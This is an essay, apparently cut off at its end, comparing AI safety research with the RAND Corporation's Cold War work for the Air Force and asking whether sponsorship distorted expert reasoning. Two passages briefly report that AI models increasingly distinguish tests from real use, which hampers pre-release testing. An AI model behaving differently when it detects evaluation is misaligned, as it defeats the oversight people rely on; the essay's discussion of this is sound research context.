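# AI Safety Research and the Missing Military Client: The Comparison with RAND and What Has Changed Since 2023

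## The claim that AI safety research has no military client

The RAND Corporation is an American non-profit research institute, best known for its work on nuclear strategy during the Cold War. The US Army Air Forces created it in 1946 as Project RAND, under a contract with the Douglas Aircraft Company, to keep some of the civilian talent that had helped win the Second World War. According to RAND's *Our History*, its first assignment was to design an earth satellite within three weeks. RAND became independent of Douglas in 1948, with the new US Air Force as its main sponsor. Its analysts studied how American bombers could survive a surprise Soviet attack and strike back. They also developed the idea of "crisis stability", which means avoiding steps that might frighten an adversary into using nuclear weapons. Few of them had any experience of war. According to Dan Wang's *The Logic of Nuclear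 Exchange and the Refinement of American Deterrence Strategy*, one early RAND strategist produced his most important work on naval strategy before he had ever seen the ocean.

AI safety research is work on preventing severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) divides it into four parts: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems in use, and preparing society for failures and misuse. A researcher might measure how much a model helps a novice who wants to make a biological weapon, or try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model so thoroughly that retraining cannot restore it. Others look for ways to supervise systems that can tell when someone is testing them. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the document. They came from AI companies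 such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, government safety institutes, universities and non-profit groups. The contributor list shows no affiliations with an armed service or defense ministry.

That absence matters to anyone who wants to learn from RAND's history, because a well-known complaint about RAND concerned its paymaster. The argument that the complaint does not apply to AI safety runs as follows:

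1. Critics of RAND held that the interests of its military sponsor bent its reasoning.
2. AI safety researchers have no such sponsor.
3. Therefore this criticism does not carry over to them.

This version of the argument is a reconstruction. Its parts appear separately in writing on AI and nuclear history, but no author seems to have combined them in these steps. The conclusion would clear AI safety researchers of only one charge and leave open whether their work is any good. The first step also depends on a stronger claim than its wording suggests, because if sponsorship was only one of several things that distorted RAND's reasoning, a field without a sponsor may still suffer from the others.

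### Nuclear comparisons in writing on AI

Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are common, but few concern the experts themselves. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 English-language works, found through academic databases and web searches, that use nuclear history or theory to draw lessons for governing AI. It excludes works that discuss the analogy without engaging seriously with a nuclear case, so the count understates how common the analogy is. The works fall into four groups, covering the early years of nuclear technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and treaties, and domestic safety regulation. Typical subjects are the physicist Leo Szilard's attempts to keep fission research secret before the bomb existed, the failed Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, and the inspections of the International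 Atomic Energy Agency.

None of the four groups deals with who paid the strategists. The closest point in Hatz's review is several authors' observation that private industry dominates AI, whereas the state controlled nuclear technology early on. Hatz lists this difference among the limits on copying nuclear institutions but draws no conclusion from it about the independence of experts. She does argue that a comparison can be useful where the cases differ, since a nuclear policy that would fail for AI is itself a lesson. AI safety research's lack of a military client could be instructive in the same way.

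Some authors take up the strategists' role instead of examining it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call for a strategy for AI that far surpasses human abilities, like the strategies nations developed for nuclear weapons. They propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which the threat of attacks on AI infrastructure discourages any one state from trying to dominate. A Hoover Institution working paper (2026) calls for someone of Henry Kissinger's breadth to write about AI and global security. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a briefing paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, draws a more direct parallel, arguing that expert communities supplied the knowledge behind safeguards against nuclear proliferation and that AI needs similar communities. All these authors treat the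 nuclear experts mostly as a model to follow.

Writers in the AI safety community have made less flattering comparisons in essays on online forums. They draw on *The Doomsday Machine*, the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, who worked at RAND in the late 1950s and later became a prominent opponent of nuclear weapons. They recognize their own urgency, long hours and sense of a mission to save the world in his account. They also dwell on the "missile gap", a Soviet lead in long-range missiles that RAND's analysts feared but that did not exist. They mention that the Air Force, RAND's sponsor, stood to gain a bigger budget from a high estimate of Soviet missiles. But the lessons they draw are mainly about the analysts, who joined a race without checking that there was one and were slow to admit the mistake.

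### Three ways the argument can fail

RAND may have been less bound to its sponsor than the critics thought. In *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*, its president, Jason Matheny, told Jordan Schneider that sponsors now pay for the work and "they own the question. We own the results." He estimated that RAND persuades a sponsor to accept a better framing of the question perhaps a third of the time. The early institute had even more freedom. Schneider describes something like a blank check from the Air Force, and RAND published work on geometry that had no obvious use for bombing. But Matheny is not a neutral witness to his own organization's independence, and a sponsor who owns the question can rule out some answers before anyone starts work. Amadae (2018), in *Computable Rationality, NUTS, and the Nuclear Leviathan*, also cites recent Cold War histories showing that military security concerns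 drove the development of game theory, operations research and systems analysis. These were the analysts' basic tools, so military concerns influenced their work even when they were free to reach any conclusion.

If RAND really was free of its military client's influence, its mistakes would need some other explanation, and AI safety researchers could no longer count on the lack of a military client to protect them from similar mistakes.

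The faults that critics saw may also have had causes other than the sponsor's money. Ellsberg recalls telling his former adviser at Harvard that he would gladly have worked at RAND without pay. He attributes the trouble to his security clearances, which gave him access to secret estimates of Soviet strength that convinced him and his colleagues they faced an emergency. A small, confident group can also go wrong without secrets or military funding. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a 2024 ethnographic study by Ahmed and colleagues found that the AI safety community relies heavily on trust and reputation, has a large influence on policy for its size, and risks becoming a monoculture.

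Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make the sharpest recent criticism of this kind in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They accuse AI companies and "AI safety" organizations of using a supposed arms race with China and speculative threats to human survival to justify rapid military adoption of AI at lower safety standards. Their criticism is of how these groups reason, so it would apply even if no military service had commissioned the reasoning.

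Khlaaf and Myers West make unusual use of Cold War history by presenting a nuclear engineer, Chauncey Starr, as the better example. Starr worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the formal analysis of technological risk. He held that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with estimating the risk, and that society decides how much of it to accept. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, in line with the risks of ordinary life. If Khlaaf and Myers West are right about Starr, working during an arms race did not have to corrupt an expert's judgment. Their case against AI safety is weaker where it treats companies and safety organizations as one group, because a company that hopes to sell to the military has a motive that a non-profit testing for dangerous abilities may lack.

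AI safety research may have acquired a sponsor. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes government institutes whose research informs decisions by government and industry, and notes that the American one signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on research and testing. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* lists the US Department of Defense and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American warhead stockpile, among the funders of research on AI and nuclear war, along with Anthropic and several private foundations. RAND itself runs an initiative on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas, and jointly commissioned the papers in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025).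 These examples fall well short of what the Air Force was to early RAND, because civilian testing institutes do not plan wars and funding a study does not commit the funder to act on it.

### Whether a client is an advantage

A client can catch mistakes as well as introduce bias, but the argument considers only the bias. An air force that has to move bombers, build shelters and train crews soon learns whether a recommendation is practical, and officers who dislike a study have good reason to look for flaws in it. Matheny told Schneider that he once asked Andrew Marshall, one of RAND's leading strategists, which of its methods had mattered most. Marshall chose war games over deterrence theory and game theory because the games made decision makers see that their assumptions were unrealistic. Such exercises require the decision makers to take part.

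On this view, the lack of an operational client is a defect, because researchers can stay wrong for a long time when nobody has to act on their work. The state of the evidence on AI makes this worry more serious. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that evidence about the risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. They add that testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use.

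A contributor to the forum thread *Eli's shortform feed* argues that the claim that the field lacks corrective feedback is greatly exaggerated, at least for alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. The contributor says that researchers can try to break one another's proposals and learn from each break, and that a good philosophical objection is also feedback. In the contributor's view, the real difficulty is that the field lacks the concepts it needs.

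RAND's record also gives reason to doubt how well a client can test research. The Air Force could check whether a base was defensible, but no one could check a theory of deterrence short of a nuclear war. The Air Force also badly overestimated the Soviet missile force. Its estimates ran to hundreds of missiles or more, but in 1961 American intelligence found four. AI safety researchers can at least experiment on the systems they worry about, which the nuclear strategists could not do with wars. The lack of a client therefore seems a modest handicap for technical work on models. It is a larger one for advice on what a government should do in a crisis, because only the people who would carry out a plan know many of the ways it could go wrong.

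### Clients, employers and customers

An operational client, in the sense used here, is a body that commissions analysis in order to act on it. In this comparison that means a military service that plans or fights wars. The term is not a standard one, and neither are the five questions that go with it. Both are tools made for this comparison out of RAND's history:

- Who pays?
- Who sets the problems?
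- Who acts on the answers?
- Who controls the information and its publication?
- What follows an unwelcome answer?

At early RAND, the Air Force was part of the answer to each of these questions, so critics could speak simply of "the sponsor". Elsewhere the answers differ from one question to the next. Governments at a 2023 summit mandated the *International AI Safety Report*, and the British government's AI Security Institute helps run its secretariat. Yet the writers had full discretion over the content, published it openly, and made no specific policy recommendations. Governments backed the report, but none commissioned it as a plan to carry out.

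Control of information deserves as much attention as money. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) observes that technology companies generate and control the data scientists need to study their products, and also fund much of the research. Ellsberg was in a comparable position because his clearances made him dependent on an interested party for his facts.

The five questions help separate three roles that discussions of AI and the military often confuse: the employer who pays the researcher, the user who relies on the research to make a decision, and the buyer of the employer's product. RAND's product was research, so the Air Force was both buyer and user. An AI company mainly sells access to models. When a safety researcher at Anthropic tests a new model for dangerous abilities, Anthropic is both the employer and the first user of the results, because it has to decide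 whether to release the model. If the Department of War (the name the US Department of Defense has used since September 2025) then buys access to that model, it becomes Anthropic's customer, but it becomes a client for the safety research only if it asks for the tests or acts on the results.

A customer can still influence research that it never commissioned. A company has reason to favor research that helps sell its products and neglect the rest, and a large military contract changes which research helps. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies (2024)* examines incentives of this general kind to assess the kinds of safety research that companies are likely to pursue, which affects what governments and philanthropists may need to fund.

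## How the Air Force shaped and used RAND's work, 1946–1962

In October 1945 General Henry "Hap" Arnold, the wartime commander of the Army Air Forces, met with a small group to plan what became Project RAND, a body of civilian scientists who would think years ahead of weapons development. The group included Donald Douglas, president of the Douglas Aircraft Company, and Franklin Collbohm, a Douglas engineer who had used new mathematical methods to improve the B-29 bombing campaigns and later ran RAND for two decades. According to *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962* (Hounshell, 1997), the project was at work by March 1946 as a separate division of Douglas.

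By 1948 managers at Douglas thought the project was hurting the company's chances of selling aircraft to the Air Force, because a bidder that also housed the buyer's adviser appeared to have a conflict of interest. RAND's staff also disliked working in a firm built around products. INFORMS's *RAND Corporation* reports that the Air Force's Chief of Staff approved the separation in February 1948, that RAND became an independent non-profit corporation on 14 May, and that Douglas formally handed over the contract on 1 November. An interest-free loan from the Ford Foundation and a bank loan it guaranteed gave the new corporation $1 million of operating capital, according to Philanthropy Roundtable.

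The change dealt with only one conflict of interest. RAND was no longer part of a company that sold bombers, but it still worked for the Air Force, which bought them.

### What the contract asked for

The Air Force's terms gave RAND a good deal of freedom. Hounshell quotes the contract as promising "independent objective analyses". In a talk to an Air Force audience in about 1955, RAND read out a longer version from Air Force Regulation 20-9, which governed the project. That version covers analyses of "the broad problems of air warfare", with the aim of recommending "preferred" methods and equipment. The office of General Curtis LeMay, who briefly oversaw research and development for the air forces, had drafted that statement of work in 1946.

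RAND and the Air Force used "preferred" as an economist would, to mean the bomber or tactic that did a given job at the lowest cost or did the most for a given budget. The speaker added that RAND's purpose was to help the Air Force get the most out of the money Congress had given it. An analyst using this definition could compare one bomber with another, or bombers with missiles, and reach an answer the generals disliked. The analyst was less likely to ask whether the country should have given some of the money to the Navy.

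### Who chose the subjects

Collbohm believed that the Air Force should not tell RAND what to study, when to finish or what to conclude, and that RAND should have only one client. Ed Barlow, who joined the staff in December 1948, describes both beliefs in *Early RAND* (Digby 2001), a collection of recollections from the alumni bulletin. In 1960, Barlow told Collbohm he was tired of Air Force problems and wanted to work on something else. Collbohm replied that he could, but there would be no money to pay him.

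RAND's 1946 satellite study began with a request from its client. LeMay asked for it because the Navy was preparing a satellite study of its own, and RAND delivered its remarkable 324-page report two days before the Navy's. RAND's anniversary volume, *Project AIR FORCE* (1996), describes the study as an early feat of imagination, though the client had prompted it.

In about 1953 the Air Force asked RAND to study its logistics, meaning its supply, transport and spare parts. RAND had almost no competence in the subject and suggested another organization, but the Air Force pressed and RAND set up a program. By contrast, when the Air Staff drew up a list of long-range problems it thought suitable for RAND in about 1954, RAND was already studying most of them or had scheduled them. The speaker in 1955 rightly offered this as evidence that the two sides understood each other. It also suggests that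 the Air Force rarely needed to give an order. By then a group of senior officers, including the directors of plans and of intelligence, was meeting RAND twice a year to review its program.

Some of RAND's work was hard to connect with any Air Force request. Charles Wolf wrote a study of foreign aid, a subject Collbohm disapproved of, but Collbohm let it go through internal review and Princeton published it in 1960. The economist Burton Klein led a small project on how weapons are developed, and concluded that the military was planning and controlling research too tightly. Parts of the Air Force were then arguing for the opposite, a system in which the service would order production tooling while engineers were still designing the aircraft. Klein's group briefed the Air Force, and in 1958 he published the argument in *Fortune* magazine.

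### How much of the money came from the Air Force

Hounshell says that the Air Force "largely" funded RAND up to 1962 but gives no percentage for any year. The main other sponsor was the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that controlled American nuclear weapons research. By 1950 it had become RAND's first sponsor outside the Air Force, and it soon provided most of the money for the Nuclear Physics Department.

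Better figures exist for how RAND divided its research budget among departments in the first half of 1949:

| Department | Share of research budget |
|---|---|
| Missiles | 29% |
| Electronics | 20% |
| Aircraft | 13% |
| Mathematics | 12% |
| Social Science | 11% |
| Nuclear Physics | 9% |
| Economics | 6% |

Missiles, electronics and aircraft together took 62 percent. Economics, which later built RAND's reputation in the Pentagon, was the smallest department. Nuclear Physics took 9 percent, so the Atomic Energy Commission's money was probably a minor part of the total in the early years. But the department's work grew after 1950 with the decision to build a hydrogen bomb.

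It is harder to say whether Air Force money changed the direction of this research. Historians of science have argued over the same question about American physics. Paul Forman held in 1985 that military funding changed the content of the field. Daniel Kevles and Roger Geiger, reviewing a later book that made a similar argument, answered that nobody had shown what the "natural" path of the science would have been. This difficulty is less severe for RAND, which was founded to study air warfare and so worked on the Air Force's kind of problem from the start. Whether the Air Force also influenced RAND's answers remains open, and individual studies are better evidence on that than budgets are.

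### Secrets, data and publication

RAND's analysts depended on other people for most of what they knew about weapons, war plans and the enemy. The Air Force gave them wide access. By the mid-1950s they had worked alongside its units in Japan, Korea and Europe, and a RAND speaker said that any valid analysis required such first-hand knowledge. About 35 people a day visited RAND's building in Santa Monica. Young officers joined research teams and brought operational experience.

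Two nuclear projects suggest how much RAND's work depended on access to secret data. In its first years the Atomic Energy Commission kept important data from RAND, and the Nuclear Physics Department went on designing a nuclear-powered bomber, the Percojet, largely on paper. More careful studies later indicated that radiation would probably kill the crew before they reached the target. After 1950 the Commission opened its files, and Bruno Augenstein, an engineer in the Electronics Department, learned that the coming hydrogen bombs would be lighter and far more powerful than RAND had expected. He saw that a bomb in the megaton range could miss by a wide margin and still destroy its target, which answered the standard objection that long-range missiles were too inaccurate to be worth building. His report of February 1954, which no outsider could have written because its argument depended on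 a secret figure, helped persuade a government committee to recommend an intercontinental missile at once.

As security rules tightened, the Nuclear Physics Department became cut off from the rest of RAND. Some colleagues avoided the mathematician Richard Bellman during his long struggle to keep his security clearance. George Dantzig's paper on the simplex method, a general technique for finding the best allocation of limited resources, stayed classified until 1951, even though factory managers could also use the method.

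Recollections and documents differ somewhat on how freely RAND could share its work. Barlow remembers an understanding that RAND would not discuss its findings outside Air Force circles. The talk of about 1955 describes a more open arrangement, with an approved distribution list that included the Army, the Navy and industrial contractors who needed the information. RAND was also issuing about 100 unclassified papers a year, had published sixteen books, and had placed reports in 40 libraries. Both accounts can be true, because a mathematician could publish nearly everything (Bellman produced some 250 papers by 1962), while a finding about bomber bases went to a much smaller audience, primarily the Air Force.

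RAND's own managers sometimes restrained its researchers. Herman Kahn, a physicist who argued that shelters and planning could make nuclear war survivable, implied in the preface to his 1958 paper "Why shelters?" that Larry Henderson, one of RAND's research managers, was unhappy about the paper going outside the Air Force. Collbohm and some senior officers disliked both the idea and Kahn's way of promoting it. Kahn's 1960 book, *On Thermonuclear War*, was not an official RAND product, and he left to found his own institute.

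### Paxson's bomber study

RAND's early leaders hoped to build a complete science of warfare. Their main tool was systems analysis, which compares whole combinations of aircraft, weapons, bases and tactics by calculating what each would achieve and cost. Edwin Paxson, a mathematician who had worked on military problems during World War II, led the first large systems analysis, which was meant to find the best way for the Air Force to bomb the Soviet Union. His team rushed to finish it after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb years earlier than the American military had expected.

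The team worked at a new scale, calculating results for more than 400,000 configurations of bombers and bombs to find the one that would do the most damage for the fewest dollars in a single-strike campaign. The answer was a very large fleet of cheap, mass-produced bombers, much like those of the Second World War, carrying atomic bombs.

Air Force officers hated RAND's answer. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, whom Hounshell quotes, almost all of them were pilots, and they had wanted a bomber that would far outperform existing aircraft. This looks like a clear case of a client rejecting an answer because it threatened something the client wanted.

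But the study was also wrong. It took no account of how little fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb's core, the United States possessed. A simplified calculation makes the effect clear. Suppose that each bomber carries one bomb, costs *c*, and has a probability *p* of reaching its target. With a budget *B*, the Air Force can buy *B*/*c* bombers and expect to deliver

(*B*/*c*) × *p*

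bombs. The best aircraft is then the one with the highest ratio of *p* to *c*. Take a cheap bomber that costs 1 unit and gets through 30 percent of the time, and an advanced one that costs 4 units and gets through 80 percent of the time. (These numbers are invented for the illustration.) With 400 units to spend, the cheap fleet delivers 120 bombs and the advanced fleet 80. Now suppose that the country has only 100 bombs. The cheap bombers deliver 30 of them and lose the other 70 along the way, while the advanced bombers still deliver 80. Once bombs are scarcer than dollars, the ranking reverses.

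The pilots therefore had a better case than their motives would suggest. Hounshell, following the historian David Jardini, calls the study a debacle. Its assumptions about fissile material and its choice of a single-strike campaign were among its flaws.

RAND reviewed its methods at length. Its analysts used the term "specification problem" for the difficulty of deciding exactly what a study should maximize or minimize, and of being sure that an optimum existed in something as large and uncertain as a nuclear war. They tried again with a study of air defense, completed in 1951, but again failed to produce a workable overall plan. Digby, who was on the staff, recalls that the team's attempt to show the military how to link radars into one information system "was a flop", although he counts the idea among RAND's lasting contributions.

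After that, RAND gave up its general theory of air warfare. Charles Hitch, who headed the Economics Department, argued for what he called suboptimization, which meant solving a limited problem well. RAND led the world in game theory, the mathematics of choices between opponents, but Hitch said, "For our purposes, Game Theory has been quite disappointing." The theory worked best for a single contest between two players with directly opposed interests, and real conflicts seldom stayed that simple.

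This retreat was the most important effect of the Air Force's displeasure on RAND in its early years. It made the studies better, because analysts could check a limited problem against facts that officers knew, but it also made them narrower. An analyst studying where to put bombers takes for granted that there will be bombers, aimed at the Soviet Union, in roughly the planned force. The officers did not impose this narrowing as a policy, and RAND's economists welcomed it for their own reasons.

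### Where to put the bombers

The best-known of the limited studies began in 1951, when the Air Force asked RAND to help choose sites for new overseas bases. The Air Force's first jet bombers had too short a range to reach the Soviet Union from the United States without help, so many of them had to operate from abroad. The planners expected a list of sites and an assignment of bombers to each that would make the force as effective as possible.

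Carl Builder, a RAND analyst writing in the anniversary volume, points out that the planners behind the request assumed they would somehow get enough warning of a Soviet attack to send off their own bombers first. The bombers would then have left, so the safety of the bases hardly mattered, and the Air Force was in effect asking how to strike first.

Albert Wohlstetter, who led the study, and his colleagues asked which arrangement would leave the United States with a usable force after a Soviet attack. In terms of the earlier calculation, they added a factor *s*, the share of bombers that survive on the ground:

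(*B*/*c*) × *s* × *p*

If the Americans always strike first, *s* is 1 for every base and drops out. A forward base is then clearly better, because it saves the expense of tankers and long flights. Suppose, again with invented figures, that basing forward costs 2 units per bomber and basing in the United States costs 4, and that half of all bombers launched get through from either place. With 400 units to spend, the forward force delivers 100 bombs and the home force 50. If a surprise attack would leave 20 percent of the forward bombers but 80 percent of those at home, the forward force delivers 20 bombs and the home force 40. Comparing different overseas sites would not have revealed that the cheaper plan had become the worse one.

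Wohlstetter's team recommended moving bombers farther from the Soviet border or keeping them in the United States, and relying more on long-range aircraft and aerial refueling. The Air Force would also have to protect essential equipment against atomic blast and abandon or strengthen many of its overseas bases. Many officers disliked the plan, and the analysts made themselves unpopular by pressing it so hard.

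The team won most of the argument. Hounshell says the study probably affected Air Force policy more than any other RAND systems study before 1962. Builder credits the team with shaking the foundations of American deterrence policy, which moved from preparing to strike first toward keeping a force that could strike back after an attack.

Historians disagree about how much this success shows about RAND as a whole. Hounshell complains that the standard accounts, including Bruce Smith's 1966 book on RAND and Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon*, treat the basing study as typical of the institution. Readers who know only Wohlstetter's study will conclude that the Air Force paid for independent thought and acted on it, while those who know only Paxson's will conclude that it threw out what it disliked. Builder's list of bold RAND ideas includes several that the services turned down or ignored for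 decades, such as floating bases and pilotless aircraft. He also says that a new idea usually had to get past skeptical specialists and nervous managers inside RAND before it reached the Air Force.

Yet the basing study is good evidence of how a client can help. The analysts had a real decision to work on, with sites, aircraft and a date. They also had the planners' assumptions, and could show that the plan depended mostly on one of them. If nobody had been about to build the bases, probably nobody would have found the mistake.

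### Shared convictions

None of this required officers to dictate conclusions, and they rarely seem to have tried. RAND's staff shared the Air Force's view of the enemy. In 1951 Nathan Leites, a RAND political scientist, published *The Operational Code of the Politburo*, which derived rules of Soviet conduct from the writings of Lenin and Stalin. One rule was that the Party must occupy any no man's land before its enemy does. Hounshell spent four years researching RAND, and every research staff member he met from the 1950s praised the book as an inspiration.

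He also observes that the more fervently the researchers believed they were saving the world, the more fiercely they guarded their independence. These attitudes were compatible because analysts who already shared the Air Force's fears could resist every instruction and still produce work that rested on its assumptions. American Heritage describes men cut off from the rest of the world, passing memos to one another, who came to regard the "RAND way" as the only legitimate way to think about the bomb.

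### The Air Force tries to take control

The hardest tests of Collbohm's independence came around 1960. One came when RAND decided to study Polaris, the Navy's missile-carrying submarine, which competed with the Air Force's bombers and missiles for the job of deterring the Soviet Union. Bill Graham, a RAND engineer, recalls that LeMay telephoned Collbohm to stop the work and, when that failed, threatened to cancel RAND's contract. Collbohm told him to go ahead and said the news would be in all the papers in the morning. RAND continued the study and found that Polaris was not such a bad idea for the country. The Air Force objected again before the report went out, but failed to stop it.

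Graham told this story decades later in a tribute to Collbohm, and was unsure of some details, including whether LeMay was Chief of Staff at the time. A 1962 Air Force document makes such stories easier to believe. In the early 1960s Congress was pressing the Air Force to spend less on outside consultants. Non-profit corporations had become controversial enough that Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Nonprofits’* (1961) defended their use as a way to combine managerial skill with objectivity. Eugene Zuckert, the Secretary of the Air Force, tried to rein RAND in and sent his deputy, Max Golden, to find a compromise. On 28 April 1962 Golden reported to Zuckert that Collbohm had told him the Air Force could give RAND what it wanted or close RAND down at once. Golden wrote that the Air Force, unlike RAND, could not risk harming the national interest, and that he had agreed to the old terms "with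 a gun at our head".

George Tanham, of RAND's Washington office, remembered a dinner at which Collbohm, after several martinis, said he would shut RAND down if the Air Force Secretary did not give in the next day. The next morning Collbohm came in smiling. The story is plausible, though Tanham names neither the Secretary nor the year.

A contractor can make that threat only if the client cannot do without its work. For more than a decade the Air Force had relied on RAND for much of its long-range thinking and had few people of its own who could do it. RAND's independence came from this reliance at least as much as from its contract. That independence was therefore likely to weaken once the Air Force learned to do its own analysis, or once RAND found other funders and the Air Force stopped seeing RAND as its own.

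### A second client in the Pentagon

Both things happened because of the Secretary of Defense. Collbohm had never wanted the Defense Department as a client. He saw it as a group of civilians who came and went, and doubted that it would last. The Defense Reorganization Act of 1958 strengthened the department. Robert McNamara, a former president of Ford who became Secretary in 1961, saw the act as a way to pull authority into his own office, according to *The History of the Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1947-1961*. To use that authority, he needed people who could question the services' requests.

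McNamara made RAND's Charles Hitch his comptroller and hired several of Hitch's colleagues. Hitch's textbook with Roland McKean, *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age*, became the new administration's working manual. Li (2016) describes another recruit, William Kaufmann, who drafted speeches and policy memorandums for McNamara and later served six more secretaries of defense. Kaufmann called himself a ghost-writer, but writing McNamara's speeches also gave him considerable influence over policy.

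The methods they brought included program budgeting, which RAND's economists had developed for the Air Force and the Air Force had rejected. Program budgeting groups spending by purpose, such as nuclear retaliation, instead of by service, so that a planner can compare an Air Force missile with a Navy one. McNamara's staff now used it to examine the Air Force's requests. The 1946 statement of work had left in the background the question of whether another service could do the job better, but McNamara, as Secretary of Defense, had good reason to ask it.

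The Secretary's office also began to pay for research at RAND itself, and the results were often unfavorable to the Air Force. Hounshell argues that this turned the Air Force against RAND, which it had created, and that earlier historians had missed this. The Air Force no longer had RAND largely to itself, and former RAND analysts were now judging its budget. It responded by building its own systems analysis staff, largely independent of RAND. RAND gained more powerful readers but lost much of the goodwill of the Air Force, its main patron, which nevertheless continued to sponsor Project RAND.

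New sponsors could be just as difficult. In 1962 two RAND consultants returned from South Vietnam with a gloomy report on the strategic hamlet program, which moved villagers into fortified settlements. The government sponsor wanted to attach a two-page rebuttal to every copy. RAND refused and said it would do no further work for that sponsor if the sponsor insisted, and the sponsor dropped the demand.

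RAND's study of the Vietcong in 1964 and 1965 turned out less well. McNamara kept asking who the Vietcong were and what drove them, and RAND agreed to find out. Guy Pauker, its specialist on Southeast Asia, organized more than 300 interviews with prisoners and defectors. The interviews indicated that the Vietcong were highly motivated and would be very hard to defeat. Pauker recalls that an assistant secretary heard the briefing but that it never reached McNamara. Collbohm, the head of RAND, then put Leon Gouré in charge of the interviews. Gouré reported that bombing was devastating the enemy's morale, and McNamara asked to hear from him after every trip. Pauker had reason to resent the change, but Digby, who had less at stake, also says that Collbohm chose Gouré partly to counter claims from Pauker's project that airpower was ineffective. If that is right, Collbohm protected the Air Force's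 central belief without being asked, even though he had twice defied the Air Force.

In 1966 RAND decided to extend its research into domestic social policy. Henry Rowen, who had worked in McNamara's Pentagon, became its president that year. In 1968 RAND opened an institute with New York City to bring the Pentagon's management methods to the city's agencies.

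## Which criticisms of the nuclear strategists depended on their sponsor, 1961–1968

While the Air Force was losing patience with RAND, several scientists and scholars publicly attacked the civilian strategists. Patrick Blackett, a Nobel Prize-winning British physicist, had helped found operational research, the scientific study of military operations. He published "Critique of Some Contemporary Defence Thinking" in the magazine *Encounter* in April 1961. Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical biologist who wrote on game theory, followed with *Strategy and Conscience* in 1964, and the political scientist Philip Green with *Deadly Logic* in 1966. Green had made much of his case in an earlier article in *Dissent*, "Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence."

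Albert Wohlstetter, who had led RAND's bomber basing study, answered the scientists in "Scientists, Seers and Strategy" (1963). Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar of international relations, reviewed the whole dispute in *Strategic Studies and Its Critics* (1968). He dismissed some of the attacks as too scurrilous to deserve a reply but thought that others raised "issues of real importance".

Not all of the critics' targets worked for the Air Force. Wohlstetter and Herman Kahn had made their names at RAND, but Green also attacked Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist, and Oskar Morgenstern, the Princeton economist who had helped invent game theory. To sort the charges, it helps to ask whether each would still apply if nobody with a stake in the answer had paid for the work, and whether it would still apply if the strategist had published all the data.

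### Charges that need neither a sponsor nor secrets

Blackett disputed the idea that a surprise attack could easily destroy a country's power to strike back. Wohlstetter had made that case in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, issued by RAND in 1958, where he argued that the requirements for deterrence were "stringent". He named Blackett, Winston Churchill and the leaders of both American parties among the many people who thought a nuclear stalemate had made all-out war unlikely. The Spectator's *Trigger Fingers* (1961) supported Blackett, saying that the deterrents on both sides "really deter".

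Blackett's objection came out of his wartime experience. According to American Heritage, operational research groups began with data on the latest operations, formed a theory to explain them, and used the theory to predict the next ones. Nobody had such data for a nuclear war. A simplified calculation with invented figures indicates how much this matters. Suppose that the United States has *n* bases and that an attacker has a probability *q* of destroying each one. If the attacks succeed or fail independently, the chance of destroying every base is

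*q*ⁿ

If *q*, the chance of destroying any one base, is 95 percent, an attack on 100 bases leaves five standing on average and has less than a 1 percent chance of destroying them all. If *q* is 99 percent, that chance rises to 37 percent. No one had measured *q*, yet a small change in it could make a hopeless attack a gamble that a desperate government might take. The assumption of independence is just as doubtful, since a single failure of warning could lead to the loss of all the bases at once.

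Wohlstetter replied in 1963 that eminence in physics gave a scientist no special authority on strategy, which needed its own careful study of what each side could do. Green quotes his description of systems analysis as applying "the method of science to the analysis of political-military strategic alternatives". Wohlstetter was right that Blackett's Nobel Prize gave him no way to determine *q*, but neither did systems analysis, and analysts who offered a precise answer were claiming more than they knew.

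Green made the charge of false precision most forcefully against Kahn, whose *On Thermonuclear War* drew on a 1958 RAND study of civil defense. The study assumed values for the size of the attack, the number of deaths and genetic injuries, and the economic damage. Green complained that Kahn gave little reason for his choices and hardly ever repeated a figure. Kahn's estimates of the deaths from a "likely" attack ranged from 2 million to 90 million.

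Kahn's argument depended on inferring that a country could survive a nuclear war from its ability to handle each of the war's effects separately. He was fairly confident that the United States could cope with radioactivity, physical destruction or heavy casualties if each occurred alone. But he admitted that "we did not look at the interaction among the effects we did study", and that he had some doubts about what would happen if they all occurred together, as they would in a nuclear war. Green reasonably treated this admission as fatal to Kahn's conclusion, though Kahn deserves some credit for printing it.

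Air Force money does not explain this mistake well. RAND numbered the study R-322-RC, using RC for research it funded itself. The study was also hardly an attempt to please the Air Force, since some senior officers disliked Kahn's shelter program.

Schelling asked pairs of people to divide $100 into two piles without consulting each other. They received money only if their divisions matched. Most chose an even split. Schelling inferred that opponents can settle on an obvious solution without talking. He suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union might observe tacit limits in the same way, for example by keeping nuclear weapons out of a limited war.

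Green objected that the stakes were tiny or imaginary, that the players had no real conflict, and that they already shared a culture. The psychologist Morton Deutsch had stirred up something like real hostility in similar experiments and had reached the opposite conclusion. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, as Schelling would have hoped, but this does not settle the matter because fear, luck or a lack of occasion would also explain it. Theories of deterrence are generally hard to test for this reason, since an attack that doesn't happen may have been deterred or may not have happened for many other reasons.

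### Rapoport and the numbers in the game

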